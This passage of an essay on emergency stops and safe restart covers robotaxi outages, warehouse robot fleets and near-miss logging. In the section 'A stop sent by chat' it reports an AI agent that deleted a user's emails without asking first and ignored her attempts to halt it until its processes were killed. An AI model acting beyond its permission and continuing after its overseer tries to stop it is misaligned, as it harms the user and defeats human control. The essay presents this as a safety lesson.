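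Staffing for an ordinary day gives little protection against this. Suppose requests normally keep the staff busy half the time, and a power cut triples them. Each hour brings an hour and a half of work, so the backlog grows by half an hour every hour. After a three-hour cut, the backlog is an hour and a half of work, and the staff need another three hours to clear it once requests return to their normal rate.

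Waymo's explanation covers only the backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Adding staff would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't connect to them.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Waymo's figure of 7,000 falls short of that proof because it counts only successful crossings. Waymo does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

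Waymo is responding by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they request confirmation less often. That makes sense at a dark traffic light, because road rules already cover what to do. Doing the same for release from an emergency stop would repeat Cruise's mistake, because someone still has to look at the aisle.

### A hundred cars in the road

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped all over Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected. The cause was still under investigation the next day.

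Police reported no injuries and said that passengers had got out safely. GDN Online reports that the doors opened but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. These accounts and the police report can all be true, since a low-speed rear-end collision may injure nobody.

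No cause has been published for the outage, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped on purpose after losing a server or broke down. Either way, a car standing still in a fast lane at night was not in a safe state, which means that whether a stop is fail-safe depends on where the machine stops.

A stopped robot can be a hazard in a warehouse. If the fleet server fails and all 40 robots halt, one may be blocking a fire door and another may be round a blind corner from a forklift. An emergency stop still has to act at once, wherever the robot is, but the operator can reduce the danger beforehand by never letting robots queue in front of exits. Workers also need a way to move a robot that has lost power. If its brakes clamp when the power fails, pushing it aside requires a separate brake release and someone who knows where to find the release.

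### Forty robots at three minutes each

Suppose the server comes back after ten minutes and all 40 robots are waiting for a person to inspect them. One worker, at three minutes a robot, frees the first after three minutes and the last after 120. The average robot waits just over an hour. Added together, the waits come to

3 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,460 minutes,

or 41 robot-hours of lost work.

In practice it takes longer, because robots already running will stop again for ordinary reasons. If each running robot needs a new release every four hours on average, the worker needs about two and three-quarter hours to catch up.

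Few people would follow this procedure to the end. After the October crash, Cruise staff had a written plan for serious incidents, but one of them told Quinn Emanuel that they had dropped it because it was "too manually intensive". Warehouse staff with 40 idle robots and lorries waiting at the dock will also take a shortcut, so managers should decide in advance which one to allow.

The table compares four ways to release a hypothetical fleet with eight robots in each of five aisles. The times for the aisle walk and the camera check are invented.

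| Method | Last robot moves after | Robot-hours lost | What the check gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, three minutes per robot | 2 hours | 41 | Nothing |
| Four workers, three minutes per robot | 30 minutes | 11 | Nothing, if all four know what to look for |
| One worker, eight minutes per aisle | 40 minutes | 16 | A close look under and behind each robot |
| One supervisor, five minutes on the cameras | 5 minutes | 3 | Everything the cameras can't see |

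Training more people to inspect robots is the best of these options, since it removes most of the delay without weakening the check. It only works if those people are in the building, and there may be only one worker on shift during a power cut at night.

### Releasing robots in groups

Walking an aisle and then releasing all eight of its robots together is a reasonable second choice, but one oversight can set eight robots moving near a person instead of one robot. Group release should apply only to robots whose only unresolved reason for stopping is the shared one.

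The worker also has to walk past every robot. A worker who inspected only two of the eight and assumed the rest were the same would miss a single trapped person three times out of four.

The worker should release each aisle straight after walking it. If the worker waits until all five are done, the first inspection will be 32 minutes old. The longer the robots stand still, the more likely it is that someone has entered an aisle that was empty when inspected, to take a short cut, fetch goods by hand or sit down on a pallet.

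Robots in a released aisle must not drive into an aisle that nobody has inspected, so the fleet server has to close the boundary between them. The order in which robots restart also matters. Photographs of the San Francisco power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. In the warehouse, the agent could work out that robot 23 has to leave before robot 17 can, and propose a sequence to the worker.

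The eight robots don't have to start together. If the server sends the resume commands five seconds apart, all eight are moving after 35 seconds, and someone who shouts when the first one sets off can still keep the others from starting. Waymo did something similar on a larger scale when it directed its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### A stop sent by chat

The machines in Wuhan and San Francisco stopped when nobody wanted them to, but in February 2026 an AI software agent kept running when its user tried to stop it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told the agent, OpenClaw, to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages from her inbox, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces along with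 a description of her screenshots.

The agent kept going while she wrote to it. She told it afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). Like the red button on robot 17, killing the processes worked without the agent's cooperation, and it required her to be in the same building.

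The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the executive's arrangement with the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered a technical process that removed her instruction to wait, according to Dataconomy (2026). So that instruction was text in the agent's working memory, and it disappeared when the memory filled up.

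This account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and one case can't show how often agents do this. But the mechanism is plausible, and the warehouse can easily rule it out by keeping the latch where the agent can't release it. The agent's instructions can also include "Never resume robot 17 without asking", which will usually help. A trial with three robots wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it appeared only at full size. The warehouse should therefore test stops with all 40 robots running and the agent's history as long as it gets by the end of a busy week.

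### Humanoids and a disputed emergency stop

Videos of misbehaving humanoids spread widely in 2026. Mint mentions a robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. These incidents are weak evidence about stops, because Mint's account doesn't establish whether anyone tried to stop either robot, or what happened if they did. They do show humanoids performing within reach of the public, without a cage like the one at the car-parts factory.

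Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he also alleges that he tried to get an emergency stop button added to protect staff, and that the company cooperated at first but then more or less abandoned the work.

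According to the law firm DDG, the complaint also alleges that Figure AI had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance without approval from the safety staff.

According to KMJournal, a Figure AI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The complaint is one side's account in a dispute over a dismissal, so it isn't proof that the emergency-stop work ever lapsed.

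### Counting what didn't happen

Near misses matter because injuries are too rare to show how well a safety system works. According to Quinn Emanuel, the woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured by a Cruise car in more than five million miles. The injury rate estimated from that one event has a 95 per cent confidence interval of one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

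To judge a release, we would need to know how often Cruise's cars moved after a collision and how often they should have stayed still, not how many miles they drove. Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations for comparable cases, but included neither frequency in its recall report.

Official reports are usually filed only after a crash. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports that the company was required to file, and it found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The required reports covered only half of these cases, and nobody knows how many more encroachments went unreported.

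If the worker presses the button and robot 17 halts a metre from the colleague, no injury register will include the event. A register won't show a disabled safeguard either until someone gets hurt, and whoever disabled it has good reason not to report it. A fleet with many successful stops can therefore have the same accident total as one that has been lucky.

The warehouse can get better evidence from its own logs. For every stop, each robot could record the cause, who reset it, how long it stood still and whether anything tripped its scanner within ten seconds after it resumed. A scanner trip that soon after a resume is a near miss, because the aisle was supposed to be clear. If that happens six times in 2,000 resumes, the supervisor has six cases to examine in a year that probably had no injuries. Robots should also log the time they spend with any safeguard bypassed, so that the record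 doesn't depend on people admitting it.

Some of the six will turn out to be swinging straps or dropped cartons. The count also omits people the scanner can't detect, so someone should watch a random sample of the other 1,994 on video.
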